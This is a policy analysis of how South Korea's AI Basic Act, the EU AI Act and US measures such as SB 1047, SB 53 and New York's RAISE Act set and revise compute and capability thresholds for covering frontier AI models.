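The ministry issued its draft decree on 8 September 2025, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critique from a Washington think tank. This was more than eight months after the assembly's vote and four and a half months before the duties took effect, so companies had a year to prepare for the Act but much less time to prepare for its details. A bill to postpone enforcement for three years failed in committee. The ministry instead promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

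Revising the decree has been quicker. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the ministry announced amendments on 21 May 2026 that were due to take effect on 21 July. They covered matters such as which groups count as disadvantaged in using AI and how public bodies buy AI products. A change to the compute figure would probably provoke more argument, but these amendments show that a Korean decree can go from public notice to legal force in about two months.

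#### What the figure covers

When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP, and probably only a few American ones had. Park cites Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, but calls such forecasts speculative. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* notes that Korea's threshold is ten times the European one and predicts that very few models will ever meet it. That prediction may be too strong, since training runs keep growing. But Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that most of its 2026 models would fall below the Korean threshold too, if Korea counts compute the same way.

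Park wants the ministry to reconsider the figure because a model's abilities now depend as much on the computation it uses while answering as on the computation used to train it. The ministry could lower the figure by decree, and the two extra conditions would make this easier. At 10^25, many ordinary models would meet the compute threshold, but those that did not use state-of-the-art technology would remain exempt. A published capability test could make the vague "state-of-the-art" condition measurable.

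In Park's translation, however, Article 32 lets the decree set only a training-compute threshold. The decree can add conditions that exclude some systems above the threshold, as it does now, but it could not cover a system below the threshold for scoring high on a capability test unless the assembly amended the Act. A legislature that wants its regulator to be able to change the measure as well as the number has to include that power in the original law.

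#### What the ministry did with its powers

Korea's experience also gives legislators a reason to worry about delegation. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that the government prioritized promoting AI over regulating it when it prepared the secondary rules. The Act also sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI, which depend on how people use a system, for example in hiring or medical devices. According to IAPP, the ministry had the power to add uses to the high-impact list but chose not to.

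Park describes a deeper change to the high-impact rules. Suppose a company buys hiring software from a developer and uses it to assess job applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, the company has duties towards the applicants. The Korean ministry's guidelines instead treat the company as a "user" whom the developer must protect, and the applicants largely lose the law's protection. The ministry made this change without amending the Korean Act. Park finds that the ministry changed the frontier AI rules far less, partly because they affect so few companies. Still, the case shows that secondary rules can substantially change a law when the statute leaves its basic terms unclear.

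After the vote, companies and their representatives tried to influence the rules. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, asked the ministry to address "serious concerns" with the draft, including how it would decide which systems are high-impact. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025), a December submission from the software industry, repeated points the group had made in October. ITIF criticized compute thresholds as blunt and preferred oversight based on performance, a position that could favour capability tests. These examples show that much of the argument moves to the ministry when a law leaves a number blank. They do not show that lobbying produced the 10^26 figure, which was already familiar from American policy.

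There is little evidence yet of how the safety duties work in practice, because the grace period covers the Act's first year and the duties apply to few systems. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. In November 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported criticism that it was still unclear who had which duties under the Act.

Park concludes that the statute should make clear who must protect whom, and that flexibility should come from technical standards. For a coverage test, this suggests that the legislature should specify the kind of developer and capability it means to cover and delegate only the method of measuring that capability.

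### A British proposal to delegate the thresholds

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) made a broader case for delegation when the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI. It recommended that the act of Parliament leave most technical details, including thresholds and evaluation metrics, to competent and properly funded authorities, which would decide them after consulting experts. It argued that putting any threshold in the act would be premature, because compute and training cost are both imperfect measures and regulators would probably need to combine several measures and update them.

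The paper proposes separating measurement from enforcement. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, would develop evaluation methods and standards as an independent technical body but would not become a regulator. The paper argues that developers might cooperate less with a body that could punish them. This division suits a coverage test because the people who write the questions would have no stake in how many companies the regulator supervises. But it also makes it easier for each body to blame the other when nobody updates the test, so the law would need to specify who must update it and by when.

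The proposal's hardest question is how to define and update a combined threshold, which it leaves to the authorities. Parliament would therefore vote for a law without knowing whether it would cover five companies or fifty. Contributors to the paper included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, though it states that they did not necessarily agree with every point. Companies that expect to take part in the later consultations have less to fear from delegation than people who will not, but their involvement in the paper does not discredit its advice.

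### The case for putting the number in the statute

A fixed number avoids that problem. Legislators know roughly whom they are regulating when they vote, and companies know the next day whether the law covers them. No official can later widen the law to cover a start-up or quietly narrow it to spare a national champion. The law also doesn't have to wait for anyone to write a test, and a crude threshold in force will protect people better than an excellent test that is still unfinished. South Korea needed more than eight months to produce a draft decree, and the American government had still not published its voluntary framework four months after the June executive order.

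The argument about delay is the most persuasive of these and also the easiest to answer. A statute can set a number that applies from the first day until a regulator adopts a capability test to replace or supplement it. If the regulator never does, the public has the same protection as under a fixed number.

To keep the regulator's power from being open-ended, the statute should state the power's purpose, set a range within which the regulator may move the threshold, and let the legislature reject a change. Some constitutions already require such limits. A fixed threshold also gives legislators less control than it seems to. As training becomes more efficient, the law will exempt, without a further vote, models far stronger than any it exempted when it passed.

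Developers' certainty depends more on when they can read the test than on who writes it. A regulator that publishes a new version a year in advance, and applies the old one to models already in training, gives developers most of the certainty of a number fixed in statute. Developers would still have to forecast their models' scores. But a developer close to the cut-off is building the kind of model the law is mainly meant to cover, so it is reasonable to ask it to prepare for a full evaluation.

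The fixed number is the better choice where no regulator has the staff to run or check a test, or where the government is likely to use a delegated power to make the law ineffective. It is also easier to defend when the duties are light, such as publishing a safety policy, because covering too much or too little then does less harm.

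## The EU AI Act: a capability definition with a compute presumption

The EU's AI Act combines two of the four designs. A regulator can amend its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but crossing the threshold only creates a presumption. The legal category depends on capability, and the Act already lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body and the regulator for these models, add benchmarks to the test.

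### How a model enters the category

Under Article 3(64) of the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it equals or surpasses what "the most advanced" general-purpose models can do. The required level therefore rises as those models improve. The definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced. The law would cover one developer at a time if only the best model counted, but it could cover dozens if every model within two years of the best did.

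The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act calls this decision designation.

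Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the first three: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute. As adopted in 2024, the annex also includes benchmark results and the number of users, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly ordinary model because many businesses depend on it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure reach, and gives bias as an example of a risk that matters more when many people use a model.

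Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators", when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a type of EU rule that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

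This power is wider than the South Korean one, which covers only a compute figure. The Commission could publish a capability test and a score above which the law treats a model as having high-impact capabilities, and the Act would not need amending.

### A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 220 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, many of them from text in smaller European languages. The training compute is 6 × (2.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The company expects the model to score 126 on Epoch's capability index, the same as GPT-4. GPT-5.2 had reached 152 by the end of 2025.

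The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it would handle such a case. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The company has to estimate its training compute before the main pretraining run starts. Once it knows that the model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the company arrived at it. If the estimate had been 9 × 10^24, the company would not have needed to notify anyone, but it would have had to keep counting, because the Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model, even after release, as part of the same model.

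*Article 52* allows the company to argue, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The simplest argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Training hasn't begun, so the company has no scores and must rely on forecasts, for example from the results of smaller models. The European Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's design, data, training methods and expected tools.

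The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Promising good safeguards won't rebut the presumption, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk. A model that needs them still counts as a model with systemic risk.

The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold and the model's forecast or actual benchmark scores. This company should have a good case, because its model's compute is only twice the threshold and the model scores 26 index points below one from 2025. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of this.

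The duties apply while the Commission is considering the company's arguments. If the model passes 10^25 FLOP on day 50 of a 100-day training run, the duties begin that day. If the Commission accepts the arguments on day 80, the company will have had those duties for 30 days. If it rejects the arguments, the duties continue.

After acceptance, the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if later reinforcement learning raises the model's scores far above the forecast. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

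Article 52 lets developers request a reassessment six months after designation, but only if the Commission designated the model using Annex XIII. A company whose arguments failed because its forecasts were unconvincing therefore has no express right to request a reassessment once it has actual scores.

A company that fails to notify the Commission risks designation and a fine. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

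### A capable model below the threshold

Suppose another company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best models in the world. By the wording of Article 51, the model belongs in the category as soon as it has those capabilities, whatever its compute. Article 52 appears to require the company to notify the Commission.

The Commission reads the notification duty more narrowly. Its guidelines explain that, until a delegated act adds other triggers, a company must notify only when its model crosses the compute threshold or when it makes a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The second company therefore doesn't have to notify, and it has no official test for whether the law covers its model. The Commission would have to notice the model and designate it. In practice, then, the law relies mostly on compute to identify models in a category it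 defines by capability.

The rule on modifications closes one gap that California's law leaves open. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company becomes a provider, the Act's term for the developer it holds responsible, if it modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original training compute. In the earlier example, one company released a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another added 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The addition is 56% of the original, so the second company would be a provider and would have to notify the Commission.

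### What technical standards can decide

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, reproduced on the legal site Springlex, extends that presumption to the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

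Articles 51 and 52 are in Section 1, "Classification Rules". Article 53, in Section 2, lists the duties of all general-purpose developers, such as keeping technical documentation. Article 55, in Section 3, adds duties for models with systemic risk. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* shows that Article 55 limits the presumption in the same way, applying it "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". Article 53 has a matching clause.

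The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request or miss a deadline. According to the Commission's online text of *Article 41*, these too are limited to Sections 2 and 3.

A standard therefore cannot decide whether a model has systemic risk. Suppose a European standard set a cut-off on a screening test, and the model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP scored below it. The company would still have to notify the Commission and take on the duties. It could present the score as evidence in its rebuttal, but the score would not create a presumption. The Commission would have to adopt a delegated act to give a score legal effect on classification.

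Standards bodies could still do much of the technical work. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols, so a standard for those evaluations could specify the questions, the tools and the number of attempts. The Commission could then adopt the same method for classification and choose the cut-off itself, as far as EU law on delegation allows.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested such a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. The standards bodies' record on high-risk AI systems, which a separate part of the Act covers, is discouraging. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard came out in October 2026. For general-purpose models, the Commission points developers to the Code of Practice, which does not carry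 the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard.

### Cheap tests in the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, uses low-cost evaluation in two ways, both for models already in the category.

Developers that sign the Code agree to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at chosen points in a model's life. These points might come when training reaches a certain amount of compute, when development enters a new stage or when the model is released more widely. If the results are worrying, the developer has to assess the model more thoroughly.

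The Code also lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one that has already been through a full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks. The developer must have no reason to expect new kinds of risk, and must know of no difference in design or safeguards that would make the new model more dangerous. The developer can then skip some of the most expensive work, including evaluation by outside experts.

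This is close to a screening evaluation, and it relies only on the order of the models' scores. But the developer has to know the reference model well, so the rule mostly helps companies that have already built one. It also takes effect too late to decide coverage.

### A benchmark test written for Article 51

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, commissioned outside experts to work out what a capability test for classification might look like. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests six public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA-diamond for hard science questions, the most difficult level of MATH, HumanEval for short programming problems, and parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench for longer software and machine-learning tasks.

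They combine the scores with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighting which captures as much as possible of the differences between models. Their worked example uses the first four benchmarks and 33 models:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator picks a reference model and uses its score as the cut-off. The example uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. The tests come in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is exempt. A model that scores 65% or higher is still exempt if it scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond and below 45% on MATH. Only the remaining models take the more expensive tests.

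Suppose the model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP gets 68% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA-diamond, 46% on MATH and 82% on HumanEval. It narrowly gets through the first two stages, but its combined score is 1.77 + 1.37 + 1.06 + 1.62 − 5.25 = 0.57. This is below the 0.99 threshold, so the model would be exempt.

The choice of benchmarks had a fairly small effect on how the models ranked. Removing any one of the four left about 96% of pairs of models in the same order, and keeping only two left between 90% and 94%, depending on which two. The choice of reference model matters a great deal. Of the 33 models, 9 are in the category if the cut-off is GPT-4o, but only 2 if it is o1-preview. Statistics can't settle which reference model to use, and the study leaves that choice to the enforcement authority.

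The example also contains a serious false negative, which the study acknowledges. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model and one of the most capable models on the list, came third from last because a badly chosen setting made it repeatedly run out of tokens before it gave an answer. It scored 50% on MMLU-Pro, so a regulator using the staged test would have exempted it at the first step. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator gets a much better result using the developer's stated method, the regulator's result should prevail.

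They suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks at both limits would cost $6,000 and take 18 days of work. If the work is paid at $100 an hour, the total is about $20,000, four times the price assumed in the earlier cost example. Even a $50,000 screen barely changed the result in that example, and most models would need only the first stage or two.

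The study recommends updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. In 2025 it already described HumanEval as probably saturated and MMLU-Pro as probably close to it, so that exact list is now mainly of historical interest. The method would still work with different benchmarks, but the study explicitly leaves open whether the method would be suitable for classification under Article 51.

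Another study in the same collection, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), recommends reserving rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that meet a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. Together, the two studies describe most of a staged test.

### The proposal to raise the threshold

The JRC also commissioned a study of the compute figure from Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla. It shares its main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, with Heim and Koessler's paper. The study recommends raising the EU figure to 10^26 FLOP to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a review twice a year.

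The main reason is the regulator's capacity. Erben and colleagues expected the 10^25 threshold to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. They were less concerned about missing efficient models, because the Commission can designate those individually.

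Their advice depended on training compute growing faster than efficiency, which they said was the case in 2025. The advice looks weaker now that efficiency seems to be improving faster than the largest training runs are growing. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure also suggests this. If the threshold were 10^26, the presumption would no longer apply to most of the Claude models released that year, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one.

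Leaving the figure at 10^25 has therefore probably kept some of the most capable models in the category. However, the category also includes many models that aren't among the most advanced, and each of their developers must accept the duties or argue for an exemption. Article 52 describes a successful rebuttal as exceptional, but if the number of models above the threshold grows as Kumar and Manning forecast, most of them will be well behind the leaders and have a good case for exemption.

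A benchmark would help with both problems. The Commission could publish a score below which it will normally accept a rebuttal, and another above which it will consider designating a model that used less compute. It could probably start by adding these scores to its guidelines, which it has promised to review as technology changes. It would need a delegated act to make a score binding.

### Why compute still decides

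The Act's text as of 27 July 2026 still contains the 10^25 figure. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act and postponed some of its deadlines, left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. A delegated act that only added benchmarks could exist as a separate document, but there is no sign of one. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation praised the Commission's power to amend the thresholds but gave no example of its use.

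Rebuttals are harder to check because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not its decisions on developers' arguments. Outsiders may therefore not learn that a rebuttal succeeded. An accepted rebuttal would also exempt only one model and leave the test unchanged.

The Commission's guidelines may partly explain its caution. They use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to indicate which models count as general-purpose. In explaining this figure, the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present, because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply, and may take benchmarks into account in future.

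Some in industry had similar doubts. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that benchmarks don't yet offer legal certainty, because they saturate, go out of use quickly and have no standard method. It supports using compute for now but also calls for a capability-based alternative. The editors of the JRC studies acknowledge that many of these problems lack a widely accepted solution.

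The regime is also new. Its duties began in August 2025 and fines a year later, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was already facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. A regulator short of staff has good reason to delay writing another test while it is still learning to apply the current one.

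These are reasonable grounds not to rely on benchmarks alone, but weaker grounds not to use them at all, since a compute threshold also goes out of date. Developers must now guess what evidence will persuade the Commission, and a published score would give them legal certainty.

The wording of Article 51(3) probably matters as well. The Commission must act "when necessary", but the article sets no date for a review and no event that would force one. The 10^25 figure stays in force until the Commission acts, so the law still works if it does nothing, and a regulator with such a fallback can easily never finish a capability test.

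## United States laws and bills: fixed numbers and powers to revise them

California's legislature has twice considered letting a state official revise the coverage test for frontier AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, and legislators took the power out of the second, SB 53, before they passed it. The federal government had a similar power for about 15 months, until President Trump revoked the executive order that created it. No official ever used any of the three powers to change a threshold, but their texts show several ways to write such a power.

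### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their most advanced models, including the results of safety tests. The Commerce Secretary had to define the "technical conditions" that made a model subject to this duty and update them regularly, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Until the Secretary defined them, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A default a thousand times lower, 10^23, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

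The secretary could probably have adopted a benchmark score instead of a compute threshold, because "technical conditions" need not mean compute. But the order didn't specify what evidence the secretary should consider or set a deadline for replacing the defaults. In September 2024 the department proposed detailed reporting rules that kept the 10^26 figure, and it had not finalized them when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A replacement order, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, directed officials to identify and suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

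The default figure had little time to matter. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden signed the order, and the first to do so, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, after the order had been revoked. While the order was in force, however, companies also had to report planned training runs. A statutory power to revise the figure would have outlasted the change of president, but a new secretary could still have declined to use it.

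### SB 1047 and its cost floor

An early version of SB 1047 included a capability test. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, that version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The bill left the method of comparison to industry practice and standard-setting organisations. That is close to delegating the coverage test to technical standards, but the bill named no organisation and made nobody responsible for publishing a cut-off. The developer of an efficient model would have had to guess which benchmarks counted and how similar the scores had to be.

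Legislators later dropped the benchmark wording and added a cost test. The version they passed in August 2024 covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figures from 2027. If it did not act in time, the original figures would have stayed in force, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a copy of the bill in an archive of AI legislation. The text of *SB 1047* would have required the agency to update the definition every year and a new Board of Frontier Models to approve each change. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already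 identified as likely to cause critical harm, similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, companies and others.

The agency could change the compute figures but not the dollar figures, which rose with inflation, according to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It performs 7.2 × 10^17 operations for each dollar, so $100 million pays for 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still have been exempt, because its training cost only about $69 million. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the cost test would exempt every model below 1.44 × 10^26 operations, including some above the original compute threshold.

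In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The power to revise the compute threshold would not have met this objection, because the agency could not have lowered the cost floor to cover such models.

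### How SB 53 lost its revision power

An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a wider power to revise the definition of a "large developer". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes this version, from July 2025. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation, and the 10^26 figure would have applied until that regulation existed. The Attorney General could then have updated the definition every year.

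Under that description, the Attorney General could have used measures other than compute, such as a capability score, a spending test or a combination, as long as the definition applied to well-resourced developers at the frontier. The office could not add developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General found that those developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

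It was sensible to let the Attorney General keep the measure up to date while allowing only the legislature to extend the law to a new class of companies. The drawback is that the legislature would have had to pass a bill before the law could cover a small company with a dangerous model. CSIS calls this procedure for adding smaller developers slower but more democratic than the EU's, and suggests that Michigan's legislators consider copying it into their own frontier AI bill.

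Legislators removed the power over the summer, one of several changes made to answer opponents' concerns, according to the same committee's September analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, the association that later lobbied the South Korean ministry, opposed it unless it was amended.

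The analysis does not link each change to a particular opponent. Still, a company that expects to need less and less compute has good reason to prefer a fixed figure, because the law will then cover fewer of its models each year. A company worried about an expanding regulator would also prefer a fixed figure.

| Text | Figure that applied first | Who could change the test | What they could change | What they had to consider |
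|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Commerce Secretary, after consulting other officials | Any technical condition | Nothing specific |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | The compute figures only | Compute used for dangerous models, federal thresholds, outside views |
| SB 53, July 2025 | 10^26 | Attorney General, by regulation | The whole definition, but not to add small or less advanced developers | Thresholds elsewhere, outside views, ease of applying the test |
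| SB 53, as enacted | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue for heavier duties | The legislature, after a yearly report | Anything | For the report, much the same as in July |

### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

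A company below the revenue threshold can still have duties, but fewer than one above it. Suppose a company with revenue of $300 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has to publish a short report when it releases the model, on matters such as the intended uses and any restrictions, and it has to report critical safety incidents to the state. If its revenue were $600 million, it would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. A company with revenue of $50 billion whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has none of these duties.

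Revenue is also a poor measure of a start-up's resources. A company that raises $5 billion from investors and spends it all on training, but sells nothing, stays in the lighter tier. It moves up only in the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million, by which time it may have trained several frontier models.

CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI tracked only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On that count, SB 53's heavier duties applied to two companies, xAI and OpenAI. The real number could be higher, because Epoch has to estimate the compute of many models and cannot see unreleased ones. The state has no better list, because the law does not require a developer that concludes it is below the threshold to tell anyone.

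The law uses capability evaluation only after the compute test has determined which developers are covered. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities, including the thresholds it uses. The developer chooses those thresholds, and a company whose models fall below 10^26 operations does not have to set any.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although federal tests found them far easier to hijack or manipulate into breaking their rules than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards are a poor reason to cover a model that can't do much harm, so this finding alone would not justify regulating DeepSeek. But a federal test could also find a dangerous capability in a model below the 10^26 threshold, and California could not extend coverage to that model without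 a new law.

SB 53 does delegate one decision that resembles the choice of a test. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a developer can follow instead of California's incident reporting rules. The designated document must be at least about as strict as California's rules, and the office must withdraw the designation if it no longer is. Legislators could use the same wording for coverage, by letting a department designate a published capability test that meets conditions in the statute.

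### The yearly review

In place of the Attorney General's power, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend whether and how to update them to keep up with technology, research and widely accepted standards. The definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

The department must look at similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and follow a federal definition as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. It must also consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. Three further considerations concern how easy a test is to apply. The department must consider how far developers can tell whether the law covers them "before beginning to train or deploy" a model, aiming for "simpler determinations" and definitions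 that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

These criteria favour tests that are simple, knowable in advance and open to outside checks. Training compute is fairly simple and knowable in advance, but outsiders have difficulty checking it, as the December 2026 disclosure about Claude showed. Revenue does well on all three criteria, although a private company's accounts may not be public.

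Outsiders with access to the model can repeat a screening evaluation. It can also be fairly simple for the developer if somebody else has chosen the questions, settings and cut-off, because the developer then only has to run the test and compare the score with the cut-off. The test can't give a firm answer before training, but the statute refers to training "or" deployment, and a developer can run the test before it deploys a model. That would be early enough for the public report, which SB 53 requires no later than the model's release, but too late for security measures during training.

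None of the three criteria rules out an evaluation. The department only has to take them into account, and determinations should be early and simple "if possible". The main instruction is for the definitions to cover models at the frontier, and a compute figure that misses many of a leading company's models does not do that, however easy it is to apply. The department could therefore recommend keeping a compute or spending test, which gives developers early notice, and adding a capability test to cover efficient models once they are built.

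The list of criteria, however, omits how many dangerous models a test misses, whereas SB 1047 would have required the agency to consider the compute used to train models identified as dangerous. A test that covered every AI developer with an office in San Francisco would be simple, knowable in advance and easy to verify, but it would be a poor way to find dangerous models. To compare tests properly, a reviewer needs evidence of their errors, which the department can still collect under its general duty to assess recent developments.

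The aim of covering the frontier also limits the review. A model two years behind the frontier might still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

#### The first report

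The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and there was no sign of it in early December 2026. The Governor of California announced a different report in November. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, wrote that one with advice from four outside experts. Its main proposals concern duties and powers, such as emergency shutdowns and limits on AI systems that design their own successors.

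The governor's announcement also mentions SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Together, these laws could give the state people able to run a capability screen or check a developer's results, though neither law uses a test score to decide coverage.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53, also treats coverage as an open question. It lists the decision about which companies should be subject to such policies among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. Under the approach in its title, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. SB 53 applies this approach much more to safety practices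 than to coverage, because a company that wrongly believes it is exempt makes no claim for the state to check.

The legislature has to adopt any change the department recommends, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An ordinary California law usually takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, so a change recommended in January 2027 would probably not take effect before January 2028. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations when the department reports would take about 10^25 by the time the change takes effect. Legislators can make an urgent law effective at once, but that requires a two-thirds majority in both houses.

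### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature has already changed its coverage test once. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation if their computing cost was at least $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, and amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

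CSIS thinks legislators probably added the distillation clause because of DeepSeek, and removed it because developers might find other ways to make small models very capable. That is a good objection to listing techniques in a statute, but the amended act covers a distilled model only if it meets the same 10^26 threshold as every other model. A capability test could have covered capable distilled models without listing techniques, because it measures what a model can do regardless of how the developer made it.

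The amendment came nine months after the legislature first passed the bill, which is quick for a statute. But it resulted from a political decision to match California and was not based on any measurement of which models the two tests would cover. Officials conducting a standing review would have to explain their reasons and could use better evidence.

Illinois SB 315 has the same coverage test as California. The main difference is that Illinois requires covered developers to bring in outside evaluators, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they did. The evaluators' results do not determine which developers the law covers.

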